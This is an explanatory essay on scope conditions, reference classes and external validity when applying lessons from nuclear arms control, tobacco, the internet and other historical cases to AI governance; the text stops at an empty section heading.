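# Scope conditions and external validity when generalizing from historical cases to AI

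## What does it mean to apply a lesson from a past technology to AI?

Applying a lesson from a past technology to artificial intelligence (AI) means taking a claim about why something happened in one historical episode and relying on it to judge what will happen with AI or what governments should do about it. People who work on AI policy do this often, especially with nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, points to proposals for an AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, the body that inspects nuclear sites), for a government effort like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and for a research center modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Each proposal rests on the belief that the older arrangement worked for reasons that will hold again. Knowledge of nuclear history is enough to check why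 the older arrangement worked, but checking whether those reasons will hold again requires knowledge of AI.

### The attempt to control atomic energy, 1944 to 1951

Before the United States had tested an atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open negotiations on controlling the bomb. Roosevelt mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk. After Hiroshima, government officials quickly took up the idea of international control. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and the administrator David Lilienthal, with J. Robert Oppenheimer as its leading physicist, proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium mines and run every nuclear activity with a military use. States would be allowed only licensed peaceful work.

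The financier Bernard Baruch, President Truman's choice to lead the negotiations, presented a harder version that June. It removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment. It also required a survey of Soviet resources at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until late in the process. Within days, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with all atomic weapons destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect and the veto kept. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

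In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) drew nine lessons from this episode for technologies such as AI. Radical proposals can become official policy. The coalition behind them will contain people with very different motives, including hard-headed believers in national power, whose support is very important but temporary. Secrecy and security fears shape the whole debate, public opinion matters, and technical experts can influence policy but get attacked as politically naive. Governments muddle through more than they plan. Workable agreements are hard to reach, and even trying to cooperate carries risks.

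Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge several limits to these lessons. They draw on a single episode, and one large shock might have changed its outcome; a historian they cite wonders what would have followed if Stalin had died in the fall of 1945. Historians have written much less about the Soviet side, so most of the evidence concerns Americans. Nuclear weapons had also destroyed two cities before the negotiations began, whereas a future technology may do no such visible harm before governments try to control it. Zaidi and Dafoe also list differences between nuclear technology and AI. States ran early nuclear work, while private companies lead in AI. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than a development in AI. The military value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can strike back after any attack, and in 2021 they saw no similar plateau for AI.

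### A lesson rewritten as a causal claim

"Radical proposals can win official support" is hard to test, because it is true of some proposals some of the time. Zaidi and Dafoe are more specific than that. They name two conditions that help: a technology that is spectacularly disruptive, and a sense of rupture or crisis in international affairs. In explaining why the Acheson-Lilienthal proposal gained ground, they also mention postwar reconstruction under growing American influence, and the organized support of the atomic scientists. All this fits the form "under conditions C, X led to Y through mechanism M":

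- C: the public and officials knew what the new weapon did to cities, a world war had discredited ordinary diplomacy, and governments were already building new international institutions.
- X: scientists with great prestige campaigned for international control.
- Y: the US government made a plan for international control its official policy.
- M: fear of the next war made officials and the public willing to listen, and the scientists' standing won their message a hearing in the press and in government.

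Some of this sorting is a matter of choice. Zaidi and Dafoe list the scientists' support as one condition among several, but one could equally well treat the sudden disclosure of the bomb as the cause and the scientists as part of the background. For later use, it matters more that every item appears somewhere, because a lesson that leaves one out seems to apply more widely than the evidence supports.

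A *case* is one bounded historical episode, studied as an instance of something more general. In this example, it is the campaign for international control. The *population* is all the cases to which the author means the claim to apply. For Zaidi and Dafoe that is roughly "powerful technologies", though someone else might classify the same events as postwar diplomacy and draw different lessons. The *target* is the situation where someone wants to apply the lesson, such as a proposal that the United States and China jointly control the most advanced AI systems. A claim has *external validity* if it holds beyond the cases it came from.

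A *scope condition* is a stated circumstance that must be present for anyone to expect the claim to hold. The obvious candidate in this case is visible danger. If people listened because they feared the bomb, then AI scientists who campaign for international control need people to feel a comparable fear, or need some substitute for it, and the events of 1946 contain no evidence about substitutes. We can see this only because the claim includes a *mechanism*, the process by which the cause produces its effect. We can look for each part of the mechanism in the target: whether the scientists have that kind of standing, whether officials are afraid, and whether anyone has a proposal ready.

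*Causal heterogeneity* means that the same cause has different effects in different cases or periods. For example, Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that secrecy in the 1940s did much harm to the quality of decisions and to trust between governments. But they also note that secrecy sometimes helps adversaries cooperate, as in Nixon's opening to China and the Oslo Accords, because leaders can make conciliatory gestures in private that a hawkish public would punish. So we can't apply the lesson "secrecy undermines cooperation" to AI without specifying what kind of secrecy, and from whom.

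### Was the claim true of the case?

The first question is whether the lesson's causal claim is true of the historical case itself, which is called *internal validity*. If the claim is false there, the lesson fails before the question of whether it applies to AI comes up.

Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose work is included in Hatz's review, conclude that the Baruch Plan failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. They infer that rivals will not accept AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a short history published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives this explanation some support. It describes the Soviets as cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report but immediately opposed to Baruch's harsher version. Perhaps, then, fairer terms would have worked.

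Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that fair terms would have brought agreement. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and would not accept foreign inspectors in the country. Any inspections open enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw little reason to bargain it away. Fair terms would not have removed any of these obstacles. The case is therefore much better evidence that unfair terms gave Moscow a reason to refuse than that fair terms would have brought agreement, though the second claim would be more useful to someone negotiating over AI.

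Because they have only one case, Zaidi and Dafoe advise against treating its outcome as the main evidence. They look instead at the many moments within the episode when people received information, formed beliefs and chose a strategy. General Leslie Groves, who headed the Manhattan Project and controlled much of what others knew about it, usually said from November 1945 onward that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away. The government's science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. In January 1946 a US war plan assumed 196 atomic bombs when the country had about seven. Such evidence would link secrecy to bad estimates, and bad estimates to weak interest in international control, even if the vote of December 1946 had gone the other way. This is the best evidence in the study, but it all comes from one government in the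 aftermath of one war, so it makes the account of the 1940s more credible without adding a second case.

### What the nuclear comparison is for

Hatz argues, based on a review of 43 works, that someone who merely finds the nuclear comparison helpful may not need all of this. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language writing that combined nuclear keywords with "artificial intelligence". She then screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging seriously with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or only proposed extending existing agreements to particular AI applications such as weapons.

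The 43 works fall into four problem areas. Some, such as Zaidi and Dafoe's, study the early development of a transformative technology and the first attempts to govern it. Some deal with international security and strategy. A large group concerns international institutions and agreements, often with the IAEA as a model. The newest group concerns domestic safety regulation and draws more on nuclear power stations and their regulators than on nuclear weapons.

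Critics object that AI is too unlike nuclear technology for the comparison to help, because AI is software, it has uses throughout the economy, private companies build it, it changes fast, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that much of the literature uses the comparison in three ways that need some common ground between the domains but no close similarity.

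One use of a past case is to supply concepts for thinking about AI. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) adapted mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side attacks because both would perish, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on critical AI infrastructure deters any one state from a bid for dominance. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the world deliberately enters a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", where "compute" means the computing power that AI needs. People also draw warnings from past cases about what fails, as Boudreaux does from the Baruch Plan. The nuclear comparison also widens the range of options people are willing to discuss, because the US government once seriously proposed handing the most powerful weapon in the world to an international authority, which makes a proposal of that size for AI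 at least discussable. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) have explicitly revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea.

Hatz's point seems strongest for the last of these. A single past case is enough to show that something is possible, and this requires only internal validity. Borrowed language is also fairly safe, because a bad fit can be informative. For example, anyone who talks about deterrence in AI soon has to explain what corresponds to a secure second strike. Warnings are a harder case, because "a plan that locks in one country's lead will fail" is as much a forecast about AI as "this plan will succeed." Ord (2022), also in the review, makes a forecast too, inferring from Soviet spies' penetration of the Manhattan Project that key ideas in AI would leak even under security as tight as at wartime Los Alamos. A warning can be a useful reason to investigate further, but once a government acts on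 it, it needs the same support as any other causal claim.

Hatz left out writing that made no recommendations and writing that discussed the analogy with little substance on the nuclear side, so the 43 works she chose lean toward authors who had already found the comparison productive. They are good evidence of how people use the comparison, but weaker evidence that it leads to true conclusions about AI.

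### Predictions and copied institutions

A prediction needs external validity because it is a claim that a cause will have its old effect in a new setting. Boudreaux and colleagues, for example, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping other states from getting the weapons. They predict no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean. This prediction is right only if mutual vulnerability mattered in the 1960s for the reason they give, shared understanding plays the same part for AI, and there is no other route to agreement. A single treaty is weak evidence for the last condition, because it shows one way to reach agreement but little about whether others exist.

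Copying an institution involves the same bet, though less obviously. A proposal for an "IAEA for AI" assumes that inspections helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and that the conditions that made them effective have a counterpart in AI. Both assumptions are open to doubt. AI Safety Fundamentals' course reader, *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, includes a chapter by Rosenthal and Stern (2019) on why nuclear weapons spread more slowly than people feared. John F. Kennedy worried in 1960 that as many as 20 countries might have them by the end of 1964, but as of 2023 only nine did. Rosenthal and Stern describe many tools working together, including export controls, sanctions and alliances that gave countries less reason to want a bomb, and they allow that the explanation may differ from state to state. Someone who credits inspections with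 the whole result could copy them to AI and leave out the tools that mattered more.

Rosenthal and Stern call acquiring weapon-usable uranium or plutonium the most important and most difficult step in making a bomb, so controlling the material does a lot to limit who can make one. Even within nuclear history, though, one form of this control, owning the uranium ore, stopped being workable. The planners of 1946 thought ore was so rare that an international authority could own all of it, and Groves had claimed a few months earlier that a trust backed by the United States controlled 97% of world output. Summerscales recounts that by the 1950s ore had proved more abundant and controlling the mines was no longer practical, and that the IAEA, founded in 1957, was given the narrower job of regulation and oversight. Copying a past policy can also reproduce its side effects. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace"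 (2024), another proposal in Hatz's review, is modeled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program, which shared civilian nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to build weapons. According to Summerscales, France, India and Pakistan were among the countries that received peaceful assistance and later developed weapons.

For Hatz, discovering that a successful nuclear policy will probably not work for AI is itself a lesson, and the debate over inspections shows why. Researchers who concluded that inspectors cannot track software the way they track uranium then asked which part of AI is physical and comes from few suppliers. Advanced chips fit that description. Sastry and colleagues (2024) keep the nuclear logic of controlling a scarce input but acknowledge its limits. Chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect, and the release of a trained model's weights, the numbers that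 make it work, has no direct nuclear parallel. Researchers could get as far as chips because they knew what nuclear safeguards depended on, not just that AI differs from uranium.

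## What is a past technology a case of?

The struggle over atomic energy after 1945 becomes a case of something only when someone assigns it to a category. The political scientist John Gerring argues in *What Is a Case Study and What Is It Good for?* (2004) that words like "case" and "population" have meaning only relative to a particular claim. France is one member of a population for a scholar who compares countries, but the whole population for a scholar who compares French provinces. Even someone writing only about the French Revolution needs some idea of other revolutions to think France worth choosing. The sociologist Charles Ragin, in *What Is a Case?* (1992), which he edited with Howard Becker, calls assigning an event to a category "casing" and treats it as a step that researchers may repeat as their ideas change.

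When someone offers nuclear control as a lesson for AI, we need to know what they take it to be a case of. At least four answers are plausible, and each leads to different comparisons.

### Four descriptions of nuclear control

If we classify the atomic bomb as a weapon, we compare it with other armaments that states have tried to limit, such as poison gas, battleships and long-range missiles, and ask whether rivals will agree to give up arms. But nuclear energy is also a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military applications, because the plants that enrich fuel for power stations can also produce the explosive material for a bomb. If we classify it that way, we compare it with biotechnology, rockets and aircraft, and ask whether an outsider can tell a peaceful facility from a military one.

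Someone interested in how governments handle secrets might classify a past technology as a state monopoly that began in wartime. Radar and codebreaking fit this category because in each case a government paid for the work, owned the results, and had to decide which allies to tell. AI fits it poorly as long as private companies lead the field.

The history of nuclear weapons, seen through Niels Bohr and other physicists, is a case of scientists foreseeing a danger and trying to prevent it. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes two similar cases. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded his fellow physicist Louis Turner not to publish the idea for a plutonium bomb. In 1975, after a moratorium that was meant to be temporary, biologists met at Asilomar and agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material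 from different organisms. Both efforts worked fairly well. But Szilard and the biologists were restraining their own profession, whereas Bohr wanted governments to restrain themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that professional norms fail once a technology promises large shifts in power or profit. If they are right, the category "dangers that scientists foresaw" includes both easy and hard problems, and the success at Asilomar is weak evidence about what AI researchers could get governments to do.

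In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, places nuclear technology in a series of new technologies that led people to call for international rules. The series starts with the telegraph, for which states founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865, and continues through aviation, outer space, stem cells and the internet. The nuclear age looks much less exceptional as part of this series.

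### The reference class problem

The choice of group matters because each group has its own track record. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and usually illustrate it with insurance. A fifty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of fifty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners. These classes have different death rates, and no fact about the person makes one of those rates the right one.

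The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem arises on every leading account of probability, not only those that define probability as a frequency. On his view, "how likely is this?" has a definite answer only after we add "given that it belongs to this class". Hans Reichenbach had earlier advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. That works tolerably for an insurer with millions of records, but there are only a few dozen past attempts to control a dangerous technology, and adding two or three conditions can leave us with one case or none.

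### Counting arms control by technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) is the most systematic attempt to define such a population. Vaynman and Volpe first observe that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, and that states have still limited many military capabilities with civilian counterparts, including reactors, rockets, aircraft and ships. So being dual-use can't alone explain why some negotiations fail.

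Their explanation is that an arms control agreement has to let each side see enough to catch cheating without exposing other secrets, and that two features of a technology determine how hard this is. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, based on the technology's physical properties, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert one version into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, while a vial of bacteria for a vaccine looks much like one for a weapon. The harder the distinction, the closer inspectors have to look. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology reveals more that has nothing to do with the agreement. Inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks, whereas inspecting a drone factory may reveal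 a lot about its other weapons and its commercial products.

Vaynman and Volpe then sorted every technology that states have used as a stand-alone weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. They found 24 and divided them into 29 episodes, because some changed character over time. The last column below counts the episodes in which they record some agreement.

| Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Integration | What the theory predicts | Examples | Some agreement |
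|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | Few obstacles | Long-range rockets after 1970, space technology before 1970 | 2 of 2 |
| Yes | High | Agreements that limit what inspectors see | Warships, aircraft, artillery | 16 of 16 |
| No | Low | Agreements with close inspection | Nuclear and chemical technology | 3 of 6 |
| No | High | A "dead zone" | Cyber weapons, drones after 2006 | 1 of 5 |

That makes 22 agreements in 29 episodes, or 76%. But in three of the 22 (airships, railcars and torpedoes), the winners of a war imposed the limits on the losers. Without those episodes, the count is 19 of 26. If we count technologies instead of episodes, 21 of 24 (88%) have come under an agreement at some time. All three figures are defensible summaries of the same table.

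The table supports the half of the theory about telling military from civilian use much better than the half about integration. Where outsiders could tell the two uses apart, states reached some agreement in all 18 episodes, and where they couldn't, in 4 of 11. The evidence for integration is the difference within those 11 episodes, between 3 of 6 outside the dead zone and 1 of 5 inside it. One more successful negotiation in the dead zone would have made the rates nearly the same, at 3 of 6 and 2 of 5. Vaynman and Volpe's codebook has explicit criteria, but anyone who scores these technologies today already knows how the negotiations turned out.

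I find their histories more convincing than their totals.

In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the talks failed because Soviet space launchers and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted extensive inspections to tell them apart, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known sites above ground. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

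Military and civilian space technology became harder to tell apart over time. In 1967 governments could accept a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit without special inspections, because early military and scientific satellites looked different from each other. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators kept asking to add the American Space Shuttle to a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. Three rounds of US-Soviet talks on such weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The two governments still signed the SALT II treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979, while the first round was stalled, so bad relations alone can't explain the failure, although they may also have cared more about missiles than about anti-satellite weapons.

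Vaynman and Volpe argue that military AI will probably look like civilian AI from the outside, because only the software reveals its purpose. It will also spread through armed forces and economies, so governments will refuse to let inspectors examine it. That puts AI in the dead zone, and they suggest limiting how states use AI instead of what they possess. The drawback is that other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

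Yet AI as a general technology wouldn't qualify for the population Vaynman and Volpe studied. They left out components (such as microprocessors), technologies that only improve weapons (such as electricity), support functions (such as communications), and methods of production. They expect AI to enable many other capabilities, which makes it more like electricity than a missile. They say that most of the technologies they left out would score as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and that no international agreement limits them, so adding them would have made the theory look stronger. But they also point out that states had little to gain from limiting these technologies. The technologies most like AI therefore have no such agreement largely because there was little demand for one, and this is weak evidence about what happens when governments do want limits.

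### Counting arms control by what states gave up

Emery-Xu and colleagues looked at much the same history and found no clear example of success. Their question was whether major powers have ever agreed to restrict the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. They explain why three well-known treaties don't count:

- The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned weapons that could harm the side using them and that nuclear weapons made largely redundant.
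- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 restricted where states could deploy nuclear weapons, not what they could develop, and few people at the time thought weapons in orbit would be effective.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defenses that would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew once they began to look viable.

They find a strong precedent for only one multilateral approach, non-proliferation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore counts as a success among attempts to stop the spread of a weapon, but it is not a precedent for major powers restraining themselves.

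None of this contradicts Vaynman and Volpe, who count any agreement, including caps on numbers and bans on battlefield use. But the answer to how often states have managed to limit a military technology could be 88%, 76%, 36% (for technologies that outsiders can't easily distinguish), 20% (for the dead zone) or zero.

The zero is hard to interpret because nobody has listed the technologies that make up the denominator. Emery-Xu and colleagues append a list of 42 arms control treaties since 1868, but a list of treaties omits every technology that states never restricted. If major powers could restrict such a technology one time in four, three failures in a row would still happen 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), so they would tell us little. Ten in a row would happen only about 6% of the time. Few technologies are as powerful and as hard to replace as nuclear weapons, so the number of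 relevant cases may well be closer to three than to ten.

The condition about substitutes creates a different problem. Whenever a state signs a treaty, a skeptic can say that it must have had something else to rely on, so no treaty could ever refute the claim. We need evidence about substitutes that is independent of the signing. Emery-Xu and colleagues have such evidence for biological weapons, since British analysts of the period thought these weapons added a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a more awkward case because it capped the battleships and aircraft carriers of each great naval power when battleships were the main measure of naval strength. It appears in the list of 42, but whether it should count depends on whether a cap on fleets restricts "development".

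They also wrongly list the START I treaty on nuclear arms and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe as relying only on national technical means (each side's own satellites and other intelligence tools). Both treaties provided for on-site inspections, as Vaynman and Volpe describe. Great powers have therefore accepted more intrusive monitoring than their list suggests, at least for weapons that inspectors could count.

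### Famous cases and the California report

Unlike the previous examples, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) does not explicitly define the population its cases belong to. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote it at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, who wanted advice on governing the most capable AI models. They say that case comparisons can yield lessons that "generalize to a broader universe of cases". Their main cases are the internet, tobacco and the energy industry, and they briefly cite pesticides, building codes and seat belts as examples of rules that worked. They describe the main cases as recent history of interaction between corporations and government, which is far too broad a universe for any of the lessons.

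Tobacco and energy both belong to a narrower class of cases, something like industries that know more than outsiders about the harm they do and that lose money if outsiders find out. Tobacco companies had confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, while publicly stressing how uncertain the science was. The first federal warning, in 1966, was a single mild line on the packet, and the companies had lobbied against anything stronger. Exxon's researchers predicted global warming quite accurately while the company called such projections speculative. AI companies plausibly belong to this class, since they know more about their models than anyone else does.

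Bommasani and colleagues add, however, that they aren't suggesting AI companies have the same motives as the oil and tobacco companies. This is fair to the AI companies, but motive is part of why the oil and tobacco companies misled the public. Without assuming the same motive, the cases support only the weaker lesson that companies with private information can mislead the public for decades. That may be enough to justify a disclosure rule, which is a low-burden precaution, but it isn't enough to predict that AI companies will hide what they know.

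The internet belongs to a different population of cases, that of systems whose early design is hard to change later. Researchers were writing about weak computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student's worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, compromised between 5 and 10 percent of all connected computers within a day, and the weaknesses persisted long after that. This could happen without anyone concealing the weaknesses. Lessons about concealment and early design therefore need separate populations, and AI might belong to only one of them.

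How these cases came to attention also affects what they can show. Bommasani and colleagues chose moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. This is a sensible way to study what was at stake, but it can't show how often early action matters, because it leaves out the moments when regulation would have made no difference. The tobacco documents became public through lawsuits, whereas a company that found a hazard, told the regulator and changed its product would leave historians much less to write about.

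A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Of 40 industries that discover a hidden danger in their products, 10 conceal it and 30 disclose it. Because scandals are memorable, 8 of the 10 concealers become well-known cases but only 3 of the 30 disclosers do. Concealment then appears in 8 of the 11 well-known cases, or 73%, when the true rate is 25%. Successful regulation is also overrepresented among well-known cases, because treaties and agencies leave archives and anniversaries that technologies nobody tried to control don't. Vaynman and Volpe partly guard against this by consulting histories of failed negotiations and by including motor vehicles, which no arms control agreement has limited.

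### Which part of AI?

The target needs the same care, because "AI" covers several things that governments might try to control, and they have different relatives.

Chips are the scarce input. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. The natural comparison is with other scarce inputs that states have kept from rivals through export controls, such as nuclear materials and missile parts. The weights of a trained model are a file, which makes them more like software or secret designs. The United States has tried to control that kind of knowledge. Under its "born secret" doctrine, ideas for building nuclear weapons are classified even if someone works them out without access to any secrets, though it remains unsettled whether the doctrine is constitutional. When a company runs a model on its own computers and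 sells access to it, the model is a service, and the consumer products in the California report become relevant. Only military AI systems, such as the software that guides an armed drone, clearly belong to the population that Vaynman and Volpe studied.

Actual proposals differ in what they target. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and restricts dangerous research while leaving current applications available. Because this would limit development by major powers, it belongs to the group of cases in which Emery-Xu and colleagues found no successes. Contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) think traditional arms control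 is poorly suited to advanced AI, and propose an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian applications. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the cartel is meant to create the distinguishability that AI lacks.

### A way to choose

No general rule picks the right class for a case, but a lesson with a stated mechanism narrows the choice considerably. The class should contain the cases that share the features the mechanism depends on, however different they are in other ways. If the lesson is that inspections fail when they reveal too much, the relevant features are distinguishability and integration, and anti-satellite weapons are a better comparison for AI than the atomic bomb. If the lesson is that states won't give up what their security depends on, the class should contain technologies with great military value and no substitutes, whether or not they have civilian uses. For the tobacco lesson,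 the features are private knowledge of harm, money at stake and weak outside checks.

We can partly check whether a feature should help define the population of cases. Distinguishability should, based on the 18 of 18 compared with the 4 of 11. Wartime origin might matter for a lesson about secrecy, but nobody has shown that it affects whether inspections work, so there is no reason to restrict inspection cases to wartime inventions.

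This criterion has two weaknesses. First, people often disagree about the mechanism, and therefore about the population. Analysts should work out the record under each mechanism and report the range. They should also settle on the features before looking at the outcomes, since it's easy to keep adding conditions until only the convenient cases are left. Second, the features can change. Röhrlich argues that the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear uses wasn't inherent in the technology but was worked out by states through political, legal and technical negotiation. Emery-Xu and colleagues raise the possibility of cryptographic methods that would verify compliance without revealing anything else about a state's activities. If such methods worked for AI, inspection would no longer force governments to choose between catching cheats and keeping secrets, and the dead zone would be the wrong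 population.

For now, an adviser on a treaty to limit AI training has reason to think that both arms control mechanisms apply. If they do, the relevant records are 1 of 5 and 0 of an unknown but probably small number. An adviser on chip exports should start from the record of export controls, where Emery-Xu and colleagues judge the precedents much stronger.

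## What are scope conditions, and how are they tested?

After choosing a population for a lesson, a researcher still has to state its scope conditions, the circumstances without which the lesson shouldn't be expected to hold. The political scientists Gary Goertz and James Mahoney begin their chapter *Scope* with Hooke's law, which holds that a spring stretches in proportion to the force pulling on it. If you pull hard enough, the spring deforms permanently and the proportion breaks down. Physicists don't reject the law for this, because they know roughly where its range ends and why, but historical lessons are rarely stated with a range.

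The sociologists Henry Walker and Bernard Cohen made the general case for stating scope conditions in *Scope Statements* (1985). Hardly any claim about social life is true everywhere, so if an author states no limits, a single contrary case refutes the claim, and readers either discard a useful idea or ignore the case. If the author states limits, only failures within them count against the claim. For example, one well-known theory holds that members of a group defer to those with higher status, but only in groups that work together on a task and care about getting it right. The theory therefore covers juries and design teams but not parties.

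Walker and Cohen wanted scope conditions stated in general terms, without names or dates. Management researchers often use a looser idea. *Boundary Conditions* (Busse, Kach and Wagner, 2017) summarizes it as the "who, where, when" of a theory and criticizes it as still vague. For example, "American biologists in the 1970s" answers all three questions but leaves out which characteristics of those biologists mattered, so readers can't tell whether the theory applies to AI researchers.

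### Why case researchers draw narrow limits

Mahoney and Goertz (2006), in *A Tale of Two Cultures*, explain why researchers who study a few cases closely tend to restrict their claims to those cases or a few more. These researchers expect causes to differ between cases (causal heterogeneity), so each case they add makes it likelier that their explanation omits a cause or gets one wrong. When fixing the explanation becomes too complicated, they prefer to write a separate theory. Theda Skocpol's theory of social revolutions covered France, Russia and China, which were agrarian states with large bureaucracies and had not been formally colonized. She developed another theory with Jeff Goodwin for more recent revolutions in the Third World. Statistical researchers have less need to restrict their claims because they want an average effect over many cases. They can treat a cause that matters in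 only a few cases as part of the error, the variation that their model leaves unexplained.

This difference affects how well findings generalize. If some combination of conditions is sufficient for an outcome throughout a population, it must be sufficient in every part of that population. An average effect may not hold in every part, since a cause that helps on average can do harm in a subgroup. But when researchers extend a claim to more cases, averages tend to be stable, while an explanation built on a few cases can fail on the next one. Anyone who applies one historical episode to AI is extending a claim to a new case, which is where case-based findings are most fragile.

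Mahoney and Goertz also show why it can be pointless to ask what a single factor does in general. In their formula, an outcome occurs either when A and B are present without C, or when A, C, D and E are present. C blocks the outcome in the first combination and helps to produce it in the second. Commercial interest in a technology may work like this, since it can make companies resist controls but can also make them welcome clear rules that let them invest.

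### Bennett's four kinds of generalization

Bennett (2022) writes in *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies* that whether case studies generalize "depends," and he describes four ways of generalizing from them.

A researcher can pick a *typical* case, such as one that a statistical model predicts well, and check whether the supposed mechanism operated in it. This can mislead if the model omits something, because a case may fit only because two rare causes outside the model cancel out. A small and varied population may have no typical case, and attempts to control dangerous technologies seem to be such a population.

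The researcher can instead choose a case that should be especially hard or easy for a theory. If the theory holds in a hard, or *least-likely*, case, that is a reason to widen its scope. For example, if even anarchist groups turn out to be hierarchical, hierarchy is probably common. If the theory fails in an easy, or *most-likely*, case, that is a reason to narrow its scope. Success in an easy case or failure in a hard one is unsurprising and changes little. In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, the United States had available funds, an emergency response office and a president who could authorize action alone, and it mobilized, though late. The World Health Organization had none of these advantages and did little. Bennett sees neither result as a reason to change the theory's scope.

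*Mechanism-based* generalization starts from the process that produced the outcome. An explanation applies more widely when the circumstances its mechanism needs are more common. Bennett imagines a voter whose party and opinions all point to candidate A but who votes for B and explains, "B is my sister-in-law." The explanation is convincing, but it applies to almost nobody else because few voters are related to a candidate. Darwin also started from close observation of a few species, but natural selection applies wherever there is life because it needs only variation, reproduction and an environment that favors some variants.

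Finally, in *typological theorizing*, a researcher sorts cases by their combination of conditions and makes a separate claim about each combination. Bennett's example is whether governments in an epidemic isolate sick people or quarantine whole areas. He suggests that they are more likely to quarantine when a disease spreads through the air, when hospitals can treat few patients and when people can't easily leave. These three yes-or-no conditions make eight types, and listing them shows which types have no cases and therefore no evidence.

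Bennett treats any scope that comes out of such work as provisional until someone tests it on other cases. He is especially wary of lessons from "best practices", because in a large population some companies do well for years by luck. Researchers have credited companies' success to their methods, then seen the companies fall back to average or worse.

### Conditions, causes and concepts

Whether something is a cause or a scope condition depends on what the author claims about it. A cause makes a difference to the outcome. A scope condition marks where the author claims that the cause makes that difference, and leaves open what happens elsewhere. In the campaign to control the atomic bomb, the scientists' lobbying was the cause, and the public's knowledge of Hiroshima was a condition. An author who calls this knowledge a second cause also claims that the campaign would have gone differently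 without it. Authors often include a condition because it is a support factor, something else the cause needs in order to have its effect.

A lesson may also fail to apply because the cause is absent from the new situation. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel treat this as a matter of construct validity, which covers the assumptions that allow a researcher to label a cause or an outcome correctly. They use external validity for the conditions that enable the cause to have an effect. In 2023 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in some AI research. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that people promptly ignored the letter, including many who had signed it. Because the field never paused, this is evidence about calls for a pause but not about what a pause achieves.

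A company that halts its own training runs after an accident doesn't provide that evidence either, because the lesson is about a pause by a whole field. These are limits on where the concept applies. If a whole field did stop, and rivals used the time to catch up before anyone agreed on rules, we would have found a limit on where the effect holds. Better definitions can settle whether a case counts as a pause, but we can learn where the effect holds only by studying other cases.

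### Too wide and too narrow

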